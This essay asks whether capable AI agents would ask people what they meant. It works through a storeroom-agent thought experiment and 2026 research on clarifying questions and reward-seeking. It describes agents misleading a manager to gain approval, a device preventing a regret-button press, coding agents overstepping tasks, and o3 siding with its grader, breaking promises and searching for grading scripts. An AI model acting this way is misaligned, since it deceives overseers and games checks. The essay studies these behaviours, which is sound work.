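Loosemore is right about a rule that covers every action. Altering somebody's brain is an action, so the AI would have to ask first, and the manager would refuse. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly treats an instruction-following AI's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour as more important than its long-term aims.

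But an agent that is required to ask still follows its objective in everything the rule allows. Suppose the storeroom agent may not touch the boxes until the manager has approved its plan. If it asks honestly whether it may throw them out, it expects to clear 80 square metres, as before. Asking whether it may get rid of "some old boxes", without mentioning the tax records, would also obey the rule, but it might raise the chance of a yes from 50% to 90%, and the agent would then expect to clear 96 square metres.

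The designers could extend the rule to cover the questions too, since a manager who heard about a plan to leave out the tax records would presumably object. The checking code would then have to recognize a misleading question when the agent proposes one. Yudkowsky's worry that programmers could also make mistakes in code meant to carry out the instruction "do what I mean" seems most serious here, because a rule that guarantees a fair question is much harder to write than a simple rule that guarantees the agent asks something.

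### The regret button

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person in a wheelchair tries to rescue their mother from a burning building with an imaginary device called an Outcome Pump. The device makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time when they don't occur. The person tells it to favour futures where their mother is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

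The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and every goal automatically includes a huge penalty for any future in which someone presses it. The penalty is meant to make the device very unlikely to do anything that would upset the user enough to press the button, but the device can also avoid the penalty by preventing the press. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them.

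The designers wanted the device to avoid causing regret, but the term they added penalizes only a press of the button. The device can satisfy that term just as well by preventing the press as by preventing the regret. The user can't remember ever pressing the button, but this doesn't show that the device has caused no regret, because it may have prevented the presses.

A device that had to wait for the user to press a "Go" button would at least do nothing if the beam fell before the user pressed it. The device would have no reason to stop the user from pressing the button, but it might have one to make a bad plan look attractive, as the storeroom agent does by leaving out the tax records.

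In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that people had misrepresented it as claiming a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. The essay is about how complicated those values are, which matters for what an AI would need to want. The Outcome Pump isn't an AI and understands nothing, but a device with the same penalty that understood its user perfectly would have the same reason to drop the beam.

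## Whether an agent that knows it can err has a reason to ask

No real agent will understand its user perfectly, and a capable one will know that it makes mistakes. This suggests a better defence of the claim that a capable AI would ask what its user meant. An agent that knows it can be wrong seems to have a reason to consult somebody, even if its builders gave it no wish to please anyone.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

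Loosemore uses this argument against the dopamine drip story and others like it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A superintelligent AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. If its designers protest that a plan conflicts with what they intended, this is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. An AI that goes ahead anyway is acting as though its reasoning could not go wrong.
4. No coherent, intelligent system could know that it is fallible and act as though it were infallible.

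Richard Loosemore thinks the AI disaster stories depend on the assumption that an AI would treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.

The first step is hard to dispute, because abstract concepts have unclear boundaries and today's knowledge may turn out to be false. An AI with limited resources also has to stop its searches early, so its conclusions can depend on where it stopped. Loosemore adds that if an AI ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake about the dopamine drip, it has probably ignored such evidence before, and an AI that did this throughout its "childhood" could hardly have become superintelligent.

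People disagree about whether anybody believes the doctrine. In the discussion in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore reports that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro readily accepted that it was implicit in the systems they were debating. The forum reply itself calls the doctrine "completely crazy" and says that Yudkowsky and others don't believe it. They disagree partly because the phrase covers two different failings, as another participant points out. An AI might do something dumb because it thinks it is correct, or it might realize the action is dumb and be compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore answers that he meant something close to the second, but only in the first does the AI believe it is infallible.

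### Whose standard the error violates

The argument goes wrong at its second step. In one of Loosemore's own examples, a gardening AI has the goal of picking strawberries. Its planning mechanism concludes that it must use a flamethrower, which would leave only smears of charcoal to deliver to the kitchen. The people in the kitchen protest, and everything else the AI knows about strawberries supports their objection. The AI has good reason to listen, because its plan won't achieve its own goal.

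The dopamine drip is different, because the plan may work. A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* imagines an AI whose goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a state extracted from its training data. It would consider advice on how to do that, but remarks about true happiness or human rights would have no bearing on its goal. A second AI, whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, could discover that it had misunderstood them and would then change what it did.

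A clash with the designers' intentions is an error by the designers' standard, but it is an error by the AI's standard only if the AI's objective refers to those intentions. This also answers the argument from the AI's history. A storeroom agent that disregards the manager's attachment to the tax records still responds to other evidence. It corrects every mistake that reduces the floor space it clears, and that is enough for it to become extremely good at clearing floors.

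Loosemore concedes in the same discussion that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the disaster stories. He isn't worried, because he thinks an AI with such a mechanism would behave too incoherently throughout its development to learn enough to outsmart humanity. That seems right about the gardener with the flamethrower, but it is much less clear for a system whose plans usually achieve its goal and merely upset people.

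### What a fallible agent would ask

Knowing it can err gives the storeroom agent a reason to ask some questions, even when the manager can't interfere. Suppose the manager is away for the week and can answer the phone but can't stop the robots. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its plan to throw the boxes out contains a mistake that would leave no cleared floor. For example, the shelves it plans to remove first might be holding up the ceiling.

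Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 90 square metres. If the manager would spot any such mistake, asking first has an expected value of 96 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60), because the agent can use the garage instead. The call is therefore worth 6 square metres. The agent will change its plan if the manager says that the shelves are holding up the ceiling, but not if the manager says only that the tax records are important.

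Now suppose the manager says only "Don't do it". Loosemore is right that this is some evidence of a mistake, but people also object to plans that would work. If the manager would object to every flawed plan and to half of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 18%. Throwing the boxes out is still worth about 82 square metres, so the agent would go ahead.

The agent would do better to ask "Why not?", which is now worth about 11 square metres. If the manager mentions the ceiling, the agent uses the garage. If the manager mentions only the tax records, and would have mentioned any problem with the ceiling, the agent throws the boxes out with more confidence than before it called. A fallible agent may therefore want to know why people object and still do what they objected to.

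These questions also become less valuable as the agent improves. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance of a mistake, having the manager check its plan is worth 0.6 square metres.

### Whether the goal itself could be a mistake

A superintelligent agent might also conclude that its goal is wrong. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that an AI better than humans at everything would be better at ethics too, and so would see that filling the world with paperclips is not worth doing.

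Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent needs a criterion to decide whether another goal would be better. While a paperclip maximizer is still reflecting, it judges goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will usually conclude that its current goal is best.

Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless a paperclip-maximizing AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maximizer agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximizer then rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

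Häggström also admits that his reply could fail if three contested philosophical views were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that sufficiently intelligent agents can discover them, and that knowing them compels such agents to act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and he acknowledges that it would be a little circular to answer this objection by assuming that stable final goals are possible.

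Even with this combination, the storeroom agent would ask about the tax records only if the true morality gave it a reason to care what the manager wanted. Häggström mentions a possibility Bostrom considered, that morality is simply about maximizing pleasure. In that case, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement experiences the most pleasure.

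### Petersen on goals that leave things open

Another defence starts from how much a stated goal leaves unspecified. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that the goal "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap when used. It also doesn't specify whether something is still a paperclip if all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, has been turned into paperclips. An AI that counted only useful paperclips would be much less threatening.

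Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the AI would have to work out its goal for itself. The difficulty is that if the AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers with *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague aims more definite. The AI looks for the reading of its goal that best fits its other aims and beliefs. He thinks this standard of overall coherence has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself.

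He gets from coherence to concern for other people in four steps:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her there.
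2. Software can copy and split itself, so an AI will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. What connects them is the goal, which forms what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".
3. The thread also runs backwards to the people who gave the AI its goal. The AI should therefore fill in the details in a way that fits their aims, and it will see that they wanted paperclips they could use.
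4. The designers' aims are connected to other people's in the same way. The AI ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen offers this as the best story he can concoct and gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. In a footnote to *Machines learning values* (2020), he calls the comfort it provided "pretty cold".

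### Whether a vague goal sends the agent to its designers

The third step, which would make the AI consult its designers, doesn't follow from the first two. An agent has reason to care about its future selves because they will carry out its present goal, but its designers' aims don't help it in this way. Petersen remarks that evolution designed humans to reproduce, yet denies that this makes reproduction our one true final goal. People can understand why evolution gave them a taste for sugar and still choose a dessert without consulting evolution's purposes.

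Even if the AI accepted the third step, it might not ask. Petersen says a superintelligence can guess why humans would want more paperclips and why they wouldn't, and an AI that guesses well would gain little from asking. His argument is therefore a better reason to think the AI would care what people meant than to think it would ask them.

To test what vagueness alone requires, suppose the storeroom agent's goal, "floor space cleared", could mean either floor with nothing on it or floor that people can use. The manager is still away and there is no skip, so the agent can't throw the boxes out. It can move them to the garage, which clears 60 square metres on either reading. Or it can pile them all in the corridor against the storeroom door, which clears 100 square metres of bare floor but no usable floor, because nobody can get in.

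What the agent does depends on how it treats the gap in its goal:

| How the agent treats the two readings | What it does | Value of asking its builders |
|---|---|---|
| The right one is whichever its builders had in mind, and it thinks each is equally likely | Asks, then follows that reading | 20 |
| Neither is right, so it always gives them equal weight | Uses the garage | 0 |
| Either will do, so it adopts the one that gives the higher score | Blocks the door | 0 |

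All three agents resolve the vagueness consistently, but only the first has a reason to ask, because its objective already refers to what its builders had in mind, which it could learn by asking. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Bostrom says this kind of learning changes "only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

The third agent is doing what Petersen calls "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. It means adjusting one's desires to suit the facts, as when someone decides that the grapes out of reach weren't worth having. Petersen warns that a value-learning agent would be under pressure to do this, much as Armstrong's agent preferred to ask Gory Gertrude. If the builders' answer would bind the third agent, it would avoid asking, since it would expect asking to lower its score from 100 to 80.

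Coherence doesn't rule out bad goals either. Petersen's first paper mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. In his later paper, Petersen accepts that coherence has to start from values the system already has, and proposes giving an AI many simple values that would together point to a complex, friendly one. This seems more promising, but the result would depend on the values the designers put in.

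Some goals may already be fully specified, leaving the agent nothing to fill in. A commenter on *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* argues that a formally defined goal is already precise, and that vagueness arises only when people match it to a higher-level description. For example, if the storeroom agent's score is the number of bare-floor pixels in an overhead camera's image, "floor space cleared" is a vague description of a precise score. Petersen allows for this possibility, saying "we would still be in serious trouble" if programmers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and if maximizing the number of such paperclips were enough to produce a superintelligence.

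### Minds built from many weak constraints

A third defence is that intelligent machines won't have fixed objectives. Loosemore associates such objectives with what he calls Canonical Logical AI, a family of designs that represent the world in explicit statements and choose actions to maximize expected utility. His alternative is *swarm relaxation*, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, with no single constraint having to hold. The system's motivation works the same way as its thinking. He says that nobody has built a logical AI with general, human-level intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all swarm relaxation intelligences.

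In a mind like this, the plan to throw out the tax records would conflict with many things, including what the records are for, what the law requires and how managers usually react. Such a mind would rarely choose a plan with so many conflicts, and they might well lead it to ask a question. This is a good reason to doubt that it would pursue one crude goal whatever the consequences.

But people also show that the architecture guarantees little. Many of those seven billion would have cleared the room without asking, and a con artist pays close attention to context while cheating people. A system that knows the manager wants the records may treat that as a constraint on its plan or as just another fact to plan around, depending on what it learned to care about, which a swarm relaxation design doesn't determine.

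One participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argues that even an AI that changes its mind about what to value has a fixed value, the process by which it does so. Another objects that this stretches the word "value" too far, since a paperclip maximizer that crashes as a result of running its code didn't have the goal of crashing. The objection seems right. We could describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of some fixed objective, but the description is useful only if it helps us predict what the system will do next.

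### Whether language models have stable objectives

The same dispute now concerns language models. Whatever aims these models have come from training, not from a utility function that developers wrote for them to maximize, so critics say that arguments about hand-written utility functions don't apply. *Contra Strong Coherence* argues that anyone who gives up the assumption of strongly coherent goals must also rethink *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources.

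There is evidence that models have fairly orderly preferences. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes tests in which larger models were more consistent across separately sampled choices. Their preferences were also more likely to be *transitive*, meaning that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Their choices better fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each option as a number with some random variation. The same paper cites work by Seror in which at least one model from each major provider acted as if guided by a utility function that encodes ethical reasoning.

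*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives the best reason for doubt. It reports that, across a range of recent models, there is a consistent gap between the preferences researchers measure and what the models act to bring about. The measured preferences could still be consistent, just as someone might always say they prefer opera to football but never buy a ticket to either. The gap matters more than the consistency for predicting whether an agent will ask questions, because an answer has value to an agent only if it helps with something the agent will act to get.

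The finding may not last. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of the expense, and they say that goal-like behaviour could still emerge in deployment or in future kinds of model. One way this could happen is *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, an assistant with separate habits of stacking boxes, tidying shelves and keeping corridors open might come to treat them all as ways of making space. It could also settle on doing what people mean, although the essay describes this process as the most plausible route to broad, misaligned goals.

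Models can also take on goals that people give them. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) is about such goals, which might last only as long as a task.

### What a partly stable objective implies

The value-of-information argument works even if the agent's goal lasts for only one task. The agent need only use the same measure of success when it decides whether to ask and when it acts on the answer. A model whose goal is floor space this afternoon and something else tomorrow will still treat this afternoon's questions as the storeroom agent would.

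If the measure changes between the question and the action, Good's theorem no longer applies. The model might ask about the tax records to respect the manager's wishes, hear that the manager needs them, and throw them out an hour later after a long series of instructions about making space. The question would have been sincere, but it would have poorly predicted what the model did next.

An agent might also care about several things at once. Suppose the manager is away but reachable, and throwing the boxes out clears 100 square metres. The agent also cares somewhat about what the manager meant, so it subtracts a penalty for throwing out boxes the manager meant to keep. As before, it thinks there is a 70% chance the manager meant to keep them, and the garage is worth 60.

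| Penalty for discarding what the manager meant to keep | Best expected value without asking | Expected value of asking what was meant | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| 50 | 65 | 72 | 7 |
| 100 | 60 | 72 | 12 |

With a penalty of 20 square metres, what the manager meant counts in the agent's objective, but the agent still has no reason to ask because it would throw the boxes out whatever the answer. Asking becomes useful only when the penalty exceeds 40 square metres, the difference between the two plans. A weak constraint in favour of people's intentions may therefore lead a model to talk about them with apparent concern but never to ask what they are.

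Some models may not calculate anything like this. A language model might ask questions because it learned to imitate people who ask them, or because its training rewarded asking. It might then ask about the tax records even when the answer has no value by any measure we could attribute to it. As with Loosemore's checking code, though, this behavior would come from how its developers built it, not from its intelligence.

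## What clarifying questions from current AI systems show

Current AI assistants ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

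Anthropic also had Claude classify its reasons for stopping. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. The storeroom agent could use most of these questions. It would have reason to ask for the key to the loading bay, a report on whether the shelves are bolted down, and approval before throwing out the boxes.

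Claude asks more clarifying questions on more complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Even if Claude judges its uncertainty well, this wouldn't show what goal its questions serve, because harder tasks leave more to find out whatever the agent's goal.

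Another simple explanation for the questions is that Anthropic trains Claude to ask them when a task is ambiguous. The sessions therefore show that a developer can build an assistant that asks, but not that Claude would have asked without that training simply because it was capable enough. Somebody is also usually there to notice a bad result in an interactive session, so an agent that cared only about having its work accepted would often have reason to ask too.

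### Similar tasks, very different rates

Controlled tests show more clearly how much the rate of asking depends on the model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking a simulated user, who supplied the information if asked. Over 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

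Three models from three companies are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effect of training. But a capable model can evidently work through 100 sessions with incomplete instructions and never ask about them, which contradicts the simplest version of the claim that a capable AI would ask.

The models that did ask often asked too late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so halfway through. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues disabled the tool for asking questions and inserted the missing information at fixed points in the task. On one set of tool-use tasks, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time without the missing information about the goal, 78% of the time when it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 44% of the time when it arrived halfway through. By 70% of the way through,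 the information no longer helped.

An agent that calculated the value of information well would therefore ask about the goal almost immediately, whether it cared about the user's intentions or only about getting its work accepted. The late questions suggest that these models weren't calculating that value very well for either purpose.

Coding agents with more freedom to act often guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five combinations of agent software and model on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would affect a shared system. The agents changed something they shouldn't have or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of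 the runs where they acted.

The agents were only slightly less ready to act when there were signs that a mistake would do more damage. This is surprising, because an agent that cared what people meant should be more careful when an error would be hard to undo, and so should one that expected people to stop it after a serious error. But Ji and colleagues ran the agents in autonomous mode, with no confirmation of individual actions, and an agent might reasonably have inferred from this that it should proceed without asking.

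### How training changes the rate

Developers can train a model to ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, the agent was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Some other methods produced similar rates of asking but differed substantially in how often they made the right decision, so a model can learn to ask often without learning when a question is needed.

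Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines software tasks in which an agent questions a simulated user before starting work. Performance often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more questions, while the burden on the user increased. The researchers therefore used rewards to train a model to ask for information that would affect the result and that users could provide.

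Some tests include a required clarification stage. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 software tasks and has every agent complete such a stage before its code is assessed. This can show how well a model gathers requirements, but not whether it would have chosen to gather them without that stage.

These studies reward or score success at a task. Learning from users' reactions would add another problem, because an assistant sees those reactions only when it does something. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant that stays silent never learns whether its help was needed. If its developers reward visible acceptance, they encourage it to step in when the user is likely to say yes. An assistant trained this way might learn to ask "Shall I tidy these files?" when the user is in a hurry, and it could have a high acceptance rate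 without understanding what the user wanted.

### Whose utility goes into the formula

Several methods published in 2026 replace the trained habit of asking with an explicit calculation of the value of information. They show what a model would need to calculate and what would give it a reason to ask.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses between asking another question and committing to an action. Its score is

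U(θ, a) − c(H)

Here θ is what the user really wants, a is the action the agent commits to, and U measures how well a fits θ. The term c(H) is the time and effort the user has spent on the conversation H. Both terms therefore measure what the user gains or loses.

The agent can't observe θ, so a language model assigns probabilities to a list of possible intentions. For each question the agent might ask, the model predicts how a user with each intention would answer and how its probabilities would change after each answer. The agent then asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts without asking.

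Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, flight recommendations and online shopping. The guessing game had an easy version, worth 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals, and a high-stakes version, worth 10 points for identifying one of 15 diseases. They compared the method with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

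Their method matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition and didn't tune their own method. As one would hope, the agent went on asking for longer about diseases than about animals. But it did worse when questions were expensive. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing game:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value-of-information method |
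|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (ask nothing) | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better never to ask. This couldn't happen on average if its estimates were perfect, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The language model's estimates must have been inaccurate, and Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

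The procedure takes the function U as an input. If a designer set U to measure the floor space cleared instead of the fit with the user's intentions, the agent would choose its questions the same way the storeroom agent does.

### REVOIR and shared rewards

The designers' choice is even plainer in REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). It treats the conversation as a cooperative game in which the agent shares the user's reward. This reward depends on the user's hidden intention and includes a penalty for the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong result. The agent never sees the true reward, so it has a language model score possible actions against its guesses about what the user wants.

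One test measured what share of a user's unstated preferences an agent satisfied in simulated cooking tasks, such as making an omelette. A user might prefer non-dairy milk, for example, or want drinks served first. Given examples of users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% for users who appeared in the examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR improved on that model by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions.

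REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a policy of always asking. Without the examples, it roughly matched that policy while asking one-eleventh as many questions. The fine-tuned model may have had an advantage because it could ask questions while it cooked, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before committing to a plan.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions, and in one version the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR asked less in that version, because a correction would give it much the same information as an answer to a question. In a comparison using a small Llama model, it was the only method that needed less clarification in total when corrections were available. Asking less makes sense if a wrong answer merely wastes a minute, but a manager's correction comes too late if the storeroom agent has already sent the tax records to the dump.

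Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also studied language models that reason before acting but don't use an explicit calculation of this kind. These models generally asked for less clarification when they put more effort into reasoning.

That result matters for the claim that a capable AI would ask, because one might expect a model that thinks longer to notice more ambiguities. It might also guess the user's intention better and so need to ask less, but better guesses would have produced better answers, and GPT-5.4 mini's answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer, not to consider whether a question would help.

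### When the questions come from a scheduler

A person who supervises several agents can't answer all their questions at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), each agent lacks one piece of information. The agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. A central controller makes these decisions for all the agents and tries to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

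This total doesn't measure how well the result fits what the person meant. The model treats intended meaning as a requirement, because an agent can't finish until it has found the missing information or the person has supplied it. The model doesn't allow an agent to act on a guess, but the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested did act on guesses.

It can be best for an agent to ask more often just because it has other work to do. Suppose the person is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. With the costs in one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person has to answer 50% of the time. An agent with one other task should ask immediately. If the person is available, the agent does the other task while it waits for the answer. If not, it searches, and withdraws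 the question if the search succeeds. The person then has to answer 75% of the time.

The two agents are equally conscientious and equally uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of the agent's motives.

Computing the exact best policy becomes impractical with many agents, so the researchers developed an approximation based on how the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than with always asking, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking about tasks in random order.

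They also ran it with real language models. GPT-6.1 Sol had to choose suppliers without knowing the longest delivery time that the buyer would accept. When the buyer was rarely available and searching was expensive, the new policy asked an average of 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, compared with 4.0 for a policy that ignored competition for the buyer's attention. The new policy's costs were 11.2% lower on average. In both cases, the scheduler decided when to ask, not the language model, so the buyer could infer nothing about the model's objective from the timing of a question.

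The three methods put different things into the calculation:

| Method | What counts as success | What counts against asking | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Fit with the user's intention | The user's time and effort | A formula that uses a language model's estimates |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | The user's reward, which the agent shares | The cost to the user of questions, answers and wrong results | A formula that uses a language model's estimates |
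| Wang and colleagues | Finishing every task with the correct requirement | Interruptions and the time spent on answers | A central controller |

In each case, designers chose to make the agent's score, or its ability to finish the task, depend on what people intended. The methods are good evidence that asking helps an agent with such an objective, but they don't show whether an agent would acquire that objective by becoming more capable.

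All three also treat a question mainly as a way of getting information. Tang and colleagues' model also lets an assistant ask for authorization, and they add that a question can be polite, make a commitment or improve the relationship even if the answer changes nothing. An assistant that asks "Is it all right if I start?" may therefore not need any information, and the person it asks can't easily tell whether it does.

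### Teaching models that the grader and the developer disagree

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 comes closer to testing whether a model aims to do what people want or what will pass inspection. Developers train models like o3 partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way could learn to do either what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as the two storeroom agents do under a strict and watchful manager.

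Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

1. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
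2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task, which doesn't mention the preferences, and compare what they do. If each copy follows whatever it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

The documents describe what the grader and the other authorities want, but never how an AI responds, so the model can't copy a described response. Describing both sides also matters, because when the researchers taught models about only one authority in early trials, the models assumed that the others would agree with it. A model that learned that the grader liked single quotation marks might then have used them because it believed users liked them too.

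Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might not have believed them or might have realized it was being tested. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority. It failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four sets of tasks, finding a slight preference for the grader instead. The researchers think this version had learned its role least well.

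They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European law used as a comparison, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

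A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
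|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the late version did what it believed the grader would reward. Its 9% is less reassuring than it looks on its own, because the model kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report, also showed a large gap for the late version and a small one for the early version.

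The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

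Højmark and colleagues list several limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs while they worked. The researchers also can't tell whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the results don't show how the released product behaves.

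### From choices to questions

The grader's approval in this experiment corresponds to acceptance, and what users or developers want corresponds to intended meaning, but only roughly. The grader scores work but can't halt it, and a general preference for double quotation marks isn't what somebody meant by a particular instruction. Still, the late version of o3 often did what it thought would pass when it had reason to think its developers wanted something else.

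The researchers recorded what code the models wrote and whether the models kept a promise, but they didn't count clarifying questions. The theory suggests that a model that sides with the grader would rather ask "How will you check this?" than "What did you want?", but that would need a separate test.

Some evidence suggests that such models look for this information without asking a person. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late versions of o3 searched for the grader, for instance by opening a grading script. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, they did so in up to a third of runs. The same paper cites an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about a hidden set of tests. In effect, the model used each of these submissions to ask the testing software, instead of a person, what would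 be accepted.

These models resemble the storeroom agent that reads the manager's old emails. A count of the questions they asked people would omit much of what they tried to learn.

### A test that would separate the motives

A better test would vary the circumstances in which the two motives lead to different questions. Suppose researchers put a model in charge of a simulated storeroom with the payoffs from the earlier examples. The model can ask the manager "What did you mean?" or "Would you object?", and each question takes as long as the robots need to clear 2 square metres.

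The researchers would vary whether the manager can find out what happened to the boxes, and whether the manager accepts only what they meant. A strict manager always objects to losing boxes they meant to keep. A hasty one lets them go 90% of the time. The earlier calculations then give these predictions:

| The manager | What an agent scored on floor space asks | What an agent scored on meaning asks | What the floor-space agent does if it hears "I meant to keep them" |
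|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, sees everything | Either question | Either question | Uses the garage |
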